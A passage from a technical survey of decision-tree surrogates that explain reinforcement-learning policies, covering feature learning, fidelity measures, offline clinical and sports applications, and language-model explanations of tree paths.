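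Bewley and colleagues wrote the controllers, so they could make sure the right features were on the list, which nobody can do for a trained network. Low accuracy also exposed the bad features in their case, but it won't always. If a wrong feature is correlated with the right one, the tree can be accurate and still be based on the wrong feature.

### Learning features from images

RAMi, short for "represent and mimic", learns its features. A neural network divides each image into a few objects, which in Flappy Bird are the background, the pillars and the bird. The network describes each object with a few numbers and learns to redraw the image from them. To find out what a number means, a person changes it and sees how the redrawn image changes. One number controls the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar, and another controls the length of the left pillar.

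If a second training run produced different numbers, the explanation of the same agent would change. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore trained pairs of these networks independently and measured how well their numbers correlated. Dividing the image into objects and giving the network the action and reward each improved the match. Standard networks without these additions showed no sign of producing the same numbers in both runs.

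RAMi then fits a tree to the teacher's advantages. Unlike CART, it chooses each split by looking ahead at the splits that could follow, using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. It scores a tree by the amount of information needed to write down both the tree and its errors, so an extra split improves the score only if it saves more information on the errors than it adds to the tree.

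The table shows how much of the variance in the advantages some of the trees removed on test data (higher is better), with the number of leaves in brackets.

| Tree | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART on raw inputs | 0.0851 (1,007) | 0.0496 (705) | 0.0479 (642) |
| M5 with constant leaves, raw inputs | 0.0959 (1,144) | 0.0454 (1,558) | 0.0437 (1,605) |
| CART on the learned objects | 0.0823 (204) | 0.0521 (375) | 0.0567 (315) |
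| RAMi | 0.0853 (62) | 0.0537 (76) | 0.0753 (83) |

RAMi's tree was the most accurate on the two Atari games and by far the smallest of these trees on all three games. On Flappy Bird, four kinds of tree that used raw inputs were more accurate, and the best of them had 18 times as many leaves. The two CART rows show that much of the reduction in size comes from the learned objects. The scores measure how well each tree predicts the advantages, so they don't directly measure how often it would pick the teacher's action.

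Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the splits as causal because the learned numbers are meant to be independent, so that one can't act as a proxy for another. This holds only to the extent that training makes them independent. Their intervention test is more convincing because it uses the teacher's own response. They set the number for the distance between bird and pillar to zero, redrew the images and gave them to the teacher. In one rule, the predicted advantage of moving down fell from 0.23 to 0.11. However, the teacher might respond unusually to redrawn images that don't look quite real.

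They also interviewed 12 reinforcement learning practitioners about the Flappy Bird agent. All 12 recognised what the learned numbers meant. Seven could interpret a saliency map (a picture that highlights influential regions), and four could interpret a tree based on pixels. Ten preferred the RAMi tree and two preferred the saliency map. The study didn't test whether the practitioners could predict the agent's actions. Liu, Sun and colleagues warn that the learned features may not have a clear meaning in every game.

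ProtoX, by Ragodos and colleagues, needs only recorded images and actions, not named features. It learns a set of typical images for each action and scores an action by the new image's weighted similarity to them. In Super Mario Bros., it might support "jump right" by showing Mario in front of a pipe and Mario in front of a hole. These images look different but call for the same action, so ProtoX first learns which images look alike and then adjusts the similarities to fit the agent's choices. However, the reader has to work out what the examples have in common, which would be explicit in a tree's tests.

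### When teacher and surrogate see different information

Suppose a Pong network sees several frames in a row, while the tree receives only the ball's current position. The ball can pass through the same position in either direction. If the network moves the paddle left in 60% of those cases and right in 40%, no tree can match its move in more than 60% of them, however large the tree is. A soft tree would learn probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a reader might conclude that the network is undecided when it is certain every time.

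*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses such mismatches for students that are neural networks. The teacher receives the true state, but the student receives only observations, a small share δ of which may be misleading. In a deterministic environment, earlier observations help to correct a misleading one, so a student that uses a long enough history loses little performance, roughly in proportion to δ.

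Randomness in the environment can make earlier observations useless. In the extreme case, the state is drawn afresh at every step, so only the current observation helps. If each observation then has a δ = 1% chance of being misleading, a 100-step episode has about a 63% chance of containing at least one misleading observation, however many earlier observations the student can use. In experiments on a simulated humanoid with noisy motors, students trained with DAgger didn't benefit from seeing more frames. A tree with the same inputs is limited in the same way.

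Information the student lacks does no harm if the teacher acts the same way in states the student can't tell apart. Song and colleagues found that teachers trained with extra motor noise often had this property and were better to copy, even in an environment with less noise. Someone who wants a good student can choose such a teacher, but someone who has to explain an existing network can't replace it with one that is easier to copy.

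A tree can also use information that its teacher network doesn't receive, such as an opponent's next move stored in a simulator. If the network's actions correlate with that move, the tree may test it and agree with the network more often. The explanation would still be false, because the network can't respond to information it doesn't receive. Designers can prevent this by using only features that they can compute from the network's inputs.

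### Working from stored episodes

Dispoto and colleagues object that DAgger and VIPER need a teacher who is available for questions throughout training. EXPLAIN replaces the questions with a fuller recording. For each state in the teacher's episodes, it stores the Q-value of every action, and it also uses the teacher's action probabilities. The surrogate has one weighted sum of the features per action and turns the sums into probabilities. Training maximises

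expected advantage of the surrogate's actions − η · Σ (surrogate's probability − teacher's probability)²

where η sets how much imitation counts. Li and colleagues' 2021 objective for trees has almost the same form and also uses only states from the teacher's episodes. The novelty is therefore smaller than the contrast with VIPER suggests. The method drops the live queries and the simulator, but it asks for more of the teacher's outputs than cloning does.

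The objective comes from a guarantee that the surrogate's return can't fall too far below the teacher's. The guarantee subtracts the square of the largest difference between the two policies, multiplied by γ / (2(1 − γ)³). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that multiplier is 495,000, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only for a surrogate that is almost identical to the teacher in every state, so the evidence for the objective has to come from experiments.

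In one experiment, a DQN balanced a pendulum by choosing among 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. Surrogates trained on three, five or ten episodes had a higher and steadier return with the advantage term than with imitation alone, probably because the advantages show which actions are interchangeable. On a Mountain Car task with 50 actions, where small errors matter less, imitation alone was enough.

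The trading experiment is closer to a real explanation. The teacher bought or sold one unit of an asset at each step, using prices, volumes and times. It was an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, rather than a neural network. The surrogate came down to a simple rule that buys if buyers' volume at the best price exceeds sellers' volume, and otherwise sells. Dispoto and colleagues say that the rule is profitable if trading is free.

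However, XGBoost's own importance scores were high for most of the features. Dispoto and colleagues present the rule as a pattern that those scores did not reveal. It could also be the profitable part of a more complicated strategy, since the advantage term rewards the surrogate for keeping that part. Counting how often the teacher's actions depart from the rule, and checking the values of the other features when they do, would help decide between these interpretations.

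### Putting a tree into words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a decision tree to the agent, writes the tests on the path to the current action as text, and asks a language model to explain the action. The paper presents the method as using only observed states and actions, but it fits the tree with DAgger, which also needs live queries to the agent. Plain behavior cloning would avoid those queries but leave gaps in the training data.

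The main tests used a rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reason for each action. Some agents searched every room before clearing anything, some cleared rubble as they found it, and some walked a fixed route and ignored everything else.

The researchers scored 20 explanations by GPT-4 for each type of situation. In situations that fitted both searching and rescuing, GPT-4 identified the searching strategy in 90% of cases when it had the tree path. It never did so when it had samples of the agent's past behaviour or no information about its behaviour, because it assumed that an agent in a rescue game would be rescuing. For agents on a fixed route, the figures were 80% with the tree path, 5% with the samples and 0% with no information about behaviour.

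The tree path covers only the current decision, so it gave little help when the agent was about to finish one goal and start another. In such cases, GPT-4 predicted the rescuing agents' next action correctly 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the samples.

The researchers also looked for invented facts, such as rubble in a room that has none. GPT-4 invented fewer facts with the tree path than with either alternative. It sometimes invented more with samples of past behaviour than with no information, because it tended to be cautious when it had no information. The number of invented facts had no clear relation to how well GPT-4 predicted the next action.

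In one study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move better with the path-based explanations than with sample-based ones, the bare text of the path, or no explanation. They did about as well as with explanations written by an expert, though only 16 cases separated the two. They did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the sample-based ones. Some participants knew that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway because it could have been true of another agent.

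The study concludes that people can't reliably detect invented facts, but the evidence is thin. The odds that participants flagged an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invented fact as when it didn't, but the standard error is so large that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. The language models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates of invention are a poor guide to those of current models.

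Even with a better language model, the explanation still depends on the tree. If the tree gives the wrong reason for a network's action, the language model can repeat that reason without inventing anything, so a check for invented facts won't catch the error. The researchers acknowledge that no explanation of this kind is guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process.

### After retraining or a change of task

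Every surrogate describes one network with one set of weights. If developers train the network further, the old tree may become wrong with no visible sign. They can check by running the new network and counting how often the tree disagrees with it. If they need a new tree, they can reuse the old states, but they have to get every action label and Q-value from the new network. With DAgger or VIPER, they also have to rerun the loop, because the new trees will make different mistakes. Someone who can't query the network needs new recordings. Developers can usually keep the features and the instructions for a language model if the network's inputs haven't changed.

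Running the old and new networks on the same states is a more reliable way to find out what retraining changed than comparing their trees, since two trees extracted from the same network can also differ. Among 29 works that summarise policies, Saulières found only two that compare one policy with another. One looks for states where the two policies differ in performance, and the other for states where they differ in preferences.

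The task can change while the network stays the same. If the pole becomes heavier, the network still takes the same action in the same state, so the tree's correct rules stay correct. But the network will now reach different states, where the tree may be less accurate, so the tree's fidelity has to be measured again. The old Q-values and safety proofs no longer apply. How well a tree carries over to a changed task can depend heavily on its original training data. In traffic experiments by Bewley and colleagues, trees trained on the largest track carried over well to other tracks, unlike those trained on the smallest.

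If developers double every reward and retrain the model, the best actions stay the same but their Q-values double. A tree that copies actions may still fit, but a linear model U-tree predicts Q-values, so its predictions will be half what they should be. If developers add a sensor or an action, they have to start again with either kind of tree, including choosing the features.

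## Surrogates for policies trained on human data

Most of the teachers described so far learned by trial and error in a simulator, and researchers could run them again to collect more states. Researchers can't give intensive care patients random doses or replay a hockey season with different shots, so they train policies on records of what people did. In driving, the aim is sometimes to reproduce human behaviour. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) trained networks on human highway driving because safety research needs simulated drivers that behave like real ones.

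A network can learn from such records by copying the recorded actions or by offline reinforcement learning, which estimates Q-values from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and outcomes. The states and actions that the records cover are called their support.

An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try an action it overrates and lower its estimate after the poor result, but an offline learner never tries the action, so its estimate stays too high. The error can also spread, because the usual training target includes the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high.

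The limits of the recorded data also affect the surrogate. Researchers can't use DAgger's loop, because they would have to let a tree treat patients to find out which states it reaches. They can still enter an invented patient into the network and record the output, but outside the support of the data that output is an unreliable extrapolation. The tree copies such outputs along with well-founded ones, and its leaves don't show which are which. It would help readers if each leaf showed how many recorded cases fall there and how often people took the recommended action.

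Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers limited it to treatments that clinicians chose fairly often. They report that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the system's 750 patient states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

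### Hockey and soccer

Sun, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Cracking the Black Box*, fitted trees to networks trained on data from professional sport. The data covered the 2018–19 National Hockey League season and ten soccer leagues in 2017–18, with more than seven million events in total. Each event combines an action, such as a pass or a shot, with the situation, including the position and speed of the puck or ball, the time left and the score. The network receives the last ten events and estimates the probabilities that the home team scores next, that the away team scores next, and that the game ends without another goal.

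This network rates actions but doesn't choose them. It learned with SARSA, whose training target uses the value of the action the players actually took next, whereas a DQN would use the highest value among the possible next actions. The network's Q-values therefore estimate what happens if both teams keep playing as professionals usually do. A tree fitted to them explains how the network rates a play, but not why a player made it.

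Sun and colleagues fitted linear model trees, with separate trees for shots and passes. Some trees copy the Q-value and others copy the action's impact, which is the change in Q-value from one event to the next:

impact = Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) − Q(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

Impact is the better measure of a player's contribution, because a player who shoots at an empty net starts with a high chance of scoring. Several standard programs ran out of memory on the data, so the researchers developed faster ways of choosing splits. The fastest fits two connected straight lines to each feature and proposes a split where they meet. It would find the bend at 8 in the earlier example, which the variance test missed. With this method, the correlations between tree and network on test data were as follows:

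| Events | Q-value | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey shots | 0.994 | 0.936 |
| Hockey passes | 0.996 | 0.920 |
| Soccer shots | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Soccer passes | 0.987 | 0.820 |

The Q-values are easier to copy because they depend heavily on the general situation. In the hockey tree for shots, the most important feature is the time left in the game. Subtracting the previous Q-value removes much of this shared part and leaves the difference the action made. For soccer passes, a correlation of 0.82 means the tree misses about a third of the variance in impact. The tree copies Q-values almost perfectly, but it is less informative about which passes helped than that score suggests.

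The hockey tree for shots is also large, with 725 splits on its ten most important features. People can read only small parts of it at a time, which can mislead them. For example, Sun and colleagues conclude from the top of the soccer tree that a through ball (a pass played between defenders) isn't the best way to set up a goal, because shots that directly follow one have lower values. By their own description, however, that split applies only to blocked shots. It also compares situations in which players chose different passes, so something else about those situations may explain the lower values.

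### Asking about plays that nobody makes

Professional players mostly shoot when they are close to the goal, so a tree fitted only to recorded shots would have few bad ones in its training data and might never learn how much distance matters. Sun and colleagues add the missing cases with a method they call action replacement. To train the tree for shots, they pick a random recorded event in which the player did something else, such as pass. They replace that action with a shot, leave the preceding events unchanged, and use the network to compute the Q-value. They then add the new input and its Q-value to the training data.

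The method suits describing the network because the network produces these values. It also provides data on rejected actions, which the original U-trees had little of. Anyone who can query the network can use the method without playing a match.

It is much weaker as a source of advice about hockey. Sun and colleagues justify it partly by noting that a network's outputs behave like weighted averages of nearby training examples. For a shot from the middle of the rink, the nearest recorded shots may come from much closer to the goal, so the network may overrate the long shot. The researchers expect replaced actions to have lower values, since skilled players usually choose well. If the network rated one higher than the recorded action, it would be impossible to tell from the records alone whether the professionals had missed a chance or the network's estimate was wrong. Separate fidelity scores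 for recorded and replaced actions would also be useful, because a tree could match the network well on recorded actions but badly on replaced ones.

The clearest success came from an early version of the hockey network. Its tree split repeatedly on the duration of events, which seemed odd to hockey experts, who could not have read the network itself. The researchers then discovered that their data processing had leaked information into the duration feature, making it correlate strongly with the Q-values. Sun and colleagues say that the fault would have been almost impossible to spot without a readable model. That is probably too strong, since shuffling the durations and watching the network's outputs change would also have exposed it.

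### Trees fitted to clinicians

In medicine, researchers often leave out the network and fit a tree directly to the human decisions. These trees show what can and can't be learned from human records. The network can be left out in other fields too. For example, *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2024) builds a racing policy directly from boosted decision trees.

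*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a soft decision tree with a memory. Each leaf outputs a probability for every treatment, a forecast of the patient's next measurements, and a list of numbers that summarises the patient's history and goes back into the tree at the next visit. The tree starts with two leaves, and training adds a split only if it improves predictions on held-out patients. To make the tree readable, the researchers harden it by keeping only the largest weight at each node. Hardening lowers accuracy, but a penalty that pushes the other weights towards zero can reduce the drop.

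They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor followed a known rule: treat anyone who has tested positive at any of the last three visits. The data also contained ten irrelevant measurements. The tree recovered the rule, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random case where the doctor acted above a random case where the doctor didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) An earlier readable method, INTERPOLE, scored 0.84 and did not recover the rule.

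Real clinicians were much harder to predict. One dataset covered 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the task was to predict whether the doctor would order a brain scan. The other covered antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients.

| Model | Simulated | Brain scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree without history | – | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
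| POETREE | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The tree did as well as the neural network, so its readable form doesn't limit its performance. Clinicians may differ from one another or respond to things the records leave out. In either case, the tree describes a loose tendency among them.

The tree for brain scans suggests that doctors order scans until they have confirmed a diagnosis and then stop, which matches a published guideline. In a separate experiment, Pace and colleagues built the guideline into the tree before training, which made training 1.4 times faster and slightly improved accuracy. A tree built this way can't be used as evidence that doctors follow the guideline, because it matched the guideline before training.

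They also use the tree to flag unusual care. In 8.4% of visits, the tree predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the doctor didn't order one. They suggest these cases may reveal flaws in the recorded decisions. Even if the probabilities are accurate, one in ten predictions made with 90% certainty will be wrong. The flagged visits are worth a second look, but the doctor may have had a good reason not to order the scan.

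Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions. POETREE scored 8.3 out of 10, the ordinary tree 9.3, and the recurrent network, shown with a list of important features, 0.3. The ordinary tree, though rated easiest to understand, was one of the worst models at predicting what clinicians do.

### Turning common practice into a policy

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fit trees to clinicians' choices and then recommend the most common treatment in each leaf. They applied this method to 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who had eight treatment options, and to 11,482 patients with sepsis, whose fluid and vasopressor doses formed 25 combinations.

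Arthritis patients usually stay on the same treatment from one visit to the next, so a single tree splits first on the previous treatment and repeats many of the same tests in each branch. An alternative model uses one tree to predict whether a patient will switch, another to predict the new treatment, and a third for the first visit. This raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 94.9%, compared with 91.8% for a recurrent network. Using separate trees made no real difference in sepsis, where clinicians adjust doses continuously.

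Nobody could try the resulting policies on patients, so the researchers estimated their results from the records. They gave each patient a weight, w, by multiplying the following ratio over all the patient's treatment decisions:

new policy's probability of the recorded treatment / clinicians' probability of it

The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns. Suppose a policy always chooses a treatment that clinicians choose half the time. Each matching decision doubles the weight, so a patient whose treatment matches the policy's choice six times has a weight of 64. If clinicians choose the treatment only 5% of the time, each match multiplies the weight by 20, and six matches give a weight of 64 million, so one such patient can determine the estimate.

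The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this problem. With 100 patients of weight 1 and one patient of weight 100, it is 200² / 10,100, or about 4, so the 101 patients provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients.

In the table, the arthritis value is 10 minus a disease activity score, averaged over visits. For sepsis, survival counts as +100 and death as −100. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data, with the effective sample size in brackets.

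| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (5.3) | 89.3 (1.7) |
| Conservative Q-learning, which stays closer to the data | −0.9 (5.7) | 67.3 (6.5) |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (1.3) | 97.9 (1.6) |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value for sepsis, 97.9, but the estimate is useless because its effective sample is fewer than two patients. It implies that about 99% of patients would survive if doctors chose doses at random, compared with about 86% in reality. Deep Q-learning's estimate of 89.3 is based on hardly more evidence. Even a tree that copied that network perfectly, with tests a reader could follow, would not show whether the policy saves lives.

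The most common treatment has far better support. In arthritis, its advantage over actual practice was fairly consistent across the 50 splits of the data. In sepsis, the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the clinicians' 71.6.

Even with better support, estimates can be biased because the method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Patients with unrecorded complications may receive unusual treatment and also do worse, which would make common treatments look better than they are. Komorowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the estimated value of a policy of giving no drugs comes entirely from patients who received none, and these were the healthiest.

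### A faithful copy of a biased policy

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) examines how a learned policy can acquire this kind of bias. The study used 21,189 intensive care stays and sorted patients' conditions into 200 groups, each of which the learner treats as one state. If a group mixes mildly and severely ill patients, the sicker ones get more treatment and also die more often. Because the learner doesn't distinguish between them, it estimates that treatment does harm.

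Here is an example with invented numbers. A group contains 500 mildly ill and 500 severely ill patients:

| Patients | Survival on a low dose | Survival on a high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 360 of 400 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Whole group | 400 of 500 (80%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |

The high dose is better for both kinds of patient, but the low dose looks better for the group as a whole. An offline learner whose data doesn't distinguish the two kinds will recommend the low dose for everyone.

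A tree fitted to this policy would also recommend a low dose. Its fidelity would be 100%, and it would correctly describe what the policy does and which inputs it uses. Its medical advice would still be wrong, especially for the patients in greatest danger. Higher fidelity can't help, because the error is in the policy. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues did not fit a tree, and their policy is a lookup table. A neural network with more detailed inputs would mix patients less crudely, but it has the same problem whenever the inputs leave out something that doctors use to judge severity. Matsson and colleagues mention an earlier deep network for sepsis that recommended lower vasopressor doses than clinicians gave to severely ill patients. This bias would produce that pattern, although other causes are possible.

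A readable tree could help a doctor notice that the doses look too low, but it can't show why, because it doesn't test the variable that separates the two kinds of patient. To find the reason, researchers have to go back to the records. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues compared patients in septic shock with other patients in the same group. When they formed the groups from standardised measurements, the patients in shock had received much higher vasopressor doses, so clinicians were clearly using information that the groups left out. The difference was much smaller when they formed new groups that gave more weight to measurements related to treatment and outcome. Researchers can check a tree in the same way, by dividing the cases in one leaf by a variable that the policy doesn't use and seeing whether doctors treated the two sets of patients differently.

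High statistical confidence does not rule out bias in the data. The learned policy rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. The confidence figure came from repeatedly resampling the same patients, which shows how much the result depends on chance, but every sample contains the same bias.

### Networks trained partly on demonstrations

There are very few published trees for networks that learned from demonstrations as well as reward. There seem to be none for deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which adds recorded play to a DQN's own experience. There also seem to be none for adversarial imitation, the method used in the highway study, in which a policy learns to produce actions that a classifier mistakes for an expert's.

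The closest case is a baseline in *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024). The teacher, SPiRL, is a neural network that controls a robot arm. It learns reusable skills from recorded demonstrations, then learns from reward which skill to use. The researchers recorded 1,000 SPiRL episodes on each task and fitted a CART tree to them, with a maximum depth of 10. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle, with the number of leaves in brackets.

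| Task | SPiRL network | CART copy | SkillTree, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 3.08 | 2.11 (987) | 3.25 (64) |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 1.16 (981) | 2.62 (64) |
| CALVIN (drawer, slider and lights) | 2.77 | 1.02 (998) | 3.00 (64) |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 (949) | 2.00 (64) |

The CART copy did worse than its teacher on every task, despite having almost 1,000 leaves. This is probably because the arm needs up to nine continuous control values at each step and the tree learned only from states that the teacher visited, rather than because of the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues didn't report how often the tree and the network agreed, or whether people had made the demonstrations, so we can't tell from this baseline how much of a demonstrator's behaviour carries over to the network and then to the tree.

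Their own method simplifies the tree's task by reducing the demonstrations to 8 or 16 skills. A soft tree learns from reward which skill to use, with a penalty for departing from the choices typical of the demonstrations, and CART then converts it into an ordinary tree. On the first kitchen task, a tree of depth 3 completed 3.03 subtasks on average. The tree shows when the arm changes from one skill to another, but a neural network still controls the movements within each skill. The skills are numbered rather than named, so the researchers ran each one separately to find out which subtasks it completed.

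The best version used only successful episodes to fit the final tree. On CALVIN, the soft tree completed 1.90 subtasks, an ordinary tree fitted to all of the soft tree's episodes completed 2.42, and one fitted to the successful episodes completed 3.00. However, this last tree would reveal little about when the soft tree goes wrong, because it was fitted without the soft tree's worst episodes.

Human judgement can also enter through the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score patients' recoveries from 1 to 5 from their discharge summaries, then learns a reward from the scores. A tree fitted to the resulting policy would partly reflect how doctors write summaries and how the language model turns them into scores. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues,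 2022) makes the reward itself readable by fitting a tree to it.

### Doctors, network or choice of cases

Suppose a tree fitted to a sepsis network gives vasopressors to patients with low blood pressure. The tree would look the same under at least three explanations of this rule. The network may have learned the rule from doctors who follow it. It may use blood pressure as a proxy for something else that doctors look at. Or the rule may appear only because of how patients were selected for the dataset.

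To distinguish the network's behaviour from the doctors', researchers can compare their choices for the same patients and concentrate on the cases where they differ, which are usually what a hospital most needs to know about. Suppose the network agrees with the doctors in 80% of cases, and the tree agrees with the network in 90%. The tree could reach 90% by matching the network in every case where the network agrees with the doctors and in only half of the others. If there are two treatments, the tree would then be no better than a coin toss at predicting the network's choice in the cases where the network departs from medical practice.

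Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, fitted separate random forests (collections of many trees) to the doctors' decisions and to the system's, then compared which features mattered in each. When critics asked why the two feature rankings differed, the developers replied that they should differ, because the doctors and the system sometimes make different decisions about the same patient. The developers accept that the rankings don't explain individual cases. Rankings can also differ by chance, so the comparison would be stronger if the doctors' and system's rankings differed more than the rankings from two forests fitted to different samples of the doctors' decisions.

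*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* avoids part of this problem by dividing patients into one fixed set of regions. It shows the clinicians' usual treatment in each region beside the recommendations of three learned policies. The regions are the same for all four, so any difference must come from the choice of treatment.

A tree's agreement with the network still can't show which inputs the network depends on. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) tested input dependence in a network trained in a simulator built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross removed inputs, measured how the network's behaviour changed, and ranked the features. Together, these methods showed that the network relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. The network still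 achieved the best possible survival rate in the simulator. A tree fitted to this network might also have tested earlier doses, but so might a tree fitted to doctors' decisions, because doctors often continue a treatment that is working.

To support claims about the doctors, researchers need evidence from the doctors themselves. They can check the tree against later decisions by the same clinicians, or show the clinicians cases that differ in one feature and ask what they would do. Experiments with simulated patients, like the one in *POETREE*, can test whether a method finds a known rule, but real doctors may follow a rule that the available features can't express.

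Researchers can detect the effect of selection by changing the rules for including patients, then retraining the network and refitting the tree. Komorowski and colleagues criticise an attempt to reproduce their work that used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Such a dataset can't show how doctors decide whether a patient needs either treatment. Tan and colleagues apply a less obvious rule, excluding intensive care stays of under 12 hours, so their data leave out patients who died or recovered very quickly. If a test disappears from the tree when excluded patients are added back, it probably reflected the selection.

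### From one dataset to another

As with the heavier pole in cart-pole, moving a network to another hospital can change the tree's fidelity because the patients may differ, but the tree's correct rules stay correct. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* reports a mortality of 14.3% in one American database and 30.6% in another. Suppose a tree matches its network for 95% of mildly ill patients and 70% of severely ill ones. Its fidelity is 92.5% if 10% of the patients are severely ill and 85% if 40% are, although neither the tree nor the network has changed.

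The inputs may also mean different things in different hospitals. When Komorowski and colleagues extended their work to a second database, they found more than 10,000 different text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. They also had to exclude many hospitals that hadn't recorded the rates of their infusion pumps. A threshold on the vasopressor dose is useful in a new hospital only if that hospital measures the dose the same way.

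Rules that describe doctors' decisions are less likely to hold elsewhere than rules that describe a network's, because doctors in other places may have different training, guidelines and equipment. Describing those doctors requires fitting a new tree to their decisions.

Sun and colleagues suggest that thresholds may be specific to one sport while the important combinations of features carry over to others, but they leave testing this to future work. Their example is blocked shots, which appear near the top of the trees for both hockey and soccer. This is weak evidence that anything about tactics carries over, because a blocked shot rarely produces a goal in either game, and the player doesn't know when shooting whether an opponent will block it. A better test would take a tree fitted to the hockey network, keep its splits on features both sports share, such as distance to the goal and time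 left, and refit only the thresholds and leaves to the soccer network. If this tree matched the soccer network almost as well as one grown from scratch, the structure would have carried over.

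## Measuring how faithful a surrogate is

To decide whether a tree matches a network, a researcher has to choose which outputs to compare and in which states. That choice can change which of two trees scores higher. Even a tree with a perfect score on every common measure can misrepresent what the network's actions depend on.

### Five measures and two trees

Write π(s) for the teacher's action in state s and π̂(s) for the surrogate's. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Most studies use one or more of these measures:

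- **Agreement on the teacher's states** = average of [π̂(s) = π(s)] over the states in the teacher's episodes
- **Agreement on the surrogate's states** = the same average over the states in the surrogate's episodes
- **Cost-weighted agreement** = 1 − Σ w(s) · [π̂(s) ≠ π(s)] / Σ w(s), where w(s) is the cost of a wrong action, such as VIPER's weight
- **Value error** = √(average of (V(s) − V̂(s))²) / max |V̂(s)|, where V(s) and V̂(s) are the rewards that teacher and surrogate collect after starting from s
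- **Difference in return** = teacher's average return − surrogate's average return

Value error is stricter than the difference in return because gains and losses can't cancel. Suppose a teacher earns 150 from one starting state and 190 from another, while a tree earns 190 and 150. Their average returns are equal, but the value error is 40/190, or 0.21.

In an invented cart-pole comparison, the teacher balances the pole for all 200 steps from each of five starting states, so its record has 1,000 states. A wrong push reduces the total reward by 1 in 990 of those states and by 195 in the other ten. Tree A balances the pole for 200 steps from three of the starting states but for only 40 from the other two. Tree B balances it for 200 steps from four of them and 190 from the fifth.

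| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the teacher's 990 easy states | 10 | 100 |
| Disagreements in the teacher's 10 critical states | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement on the teacher's states | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Agreement on the tree's own states | 544 of 680 (80.0%) | 891 of 990 (90.0%) |
| Cost-weighted agreement | 66.5% | 96.6% |
| Value error | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Average return (teacher: 200) | 136 | 198 |

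Tree A scores better than Tree B on the most common measure but worse on all the others. Tree B is clearly the better controller, but which tree is the better explanation depends on the question. Tree A is wrong in only 15 of 1,000 states, which makes it a good guide to what the network usually does, but it is wrong half the time about how the network saves a falling pole.

Agreement also needs a baseline. If a driving network brakes in 5% of states, a single-leaf tree that never brakes agrees with it in 95% of them.

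For some uses, a surrogate doesn't need to match the agent closely. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of both the agent and its environment to generate imagined episodes, picks the situations most likely to end in failure, and then runs those in the real simulator. The model reproduced 79% to 82% of the variance in the agent's actions on a parking task and a simulated humanoid, but only 64% on a driving task with camera images. Yet imagined and real episode lengths correlated more strongly on the driving task (0.82) than on parking (0.74), so a poorer match on individual actions didn't mean a poorer forecast of episode length. The forecasts only had to rank risky situations near the top, because the simulator then checked each one selected.

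### Bewley's dilemma

Zhi-Hua Zhou pointed out in 2004 that a surrogate for a classifier can't always have both high fidelity and high accuracy. If a network labels a healthy patient as ill, a tree gains fidelity by repeating the mistake and accuracy by correcting it. Zhou concluded that researchers should decide whether they want a good classifier or a good description of the network, and optimise only for that.

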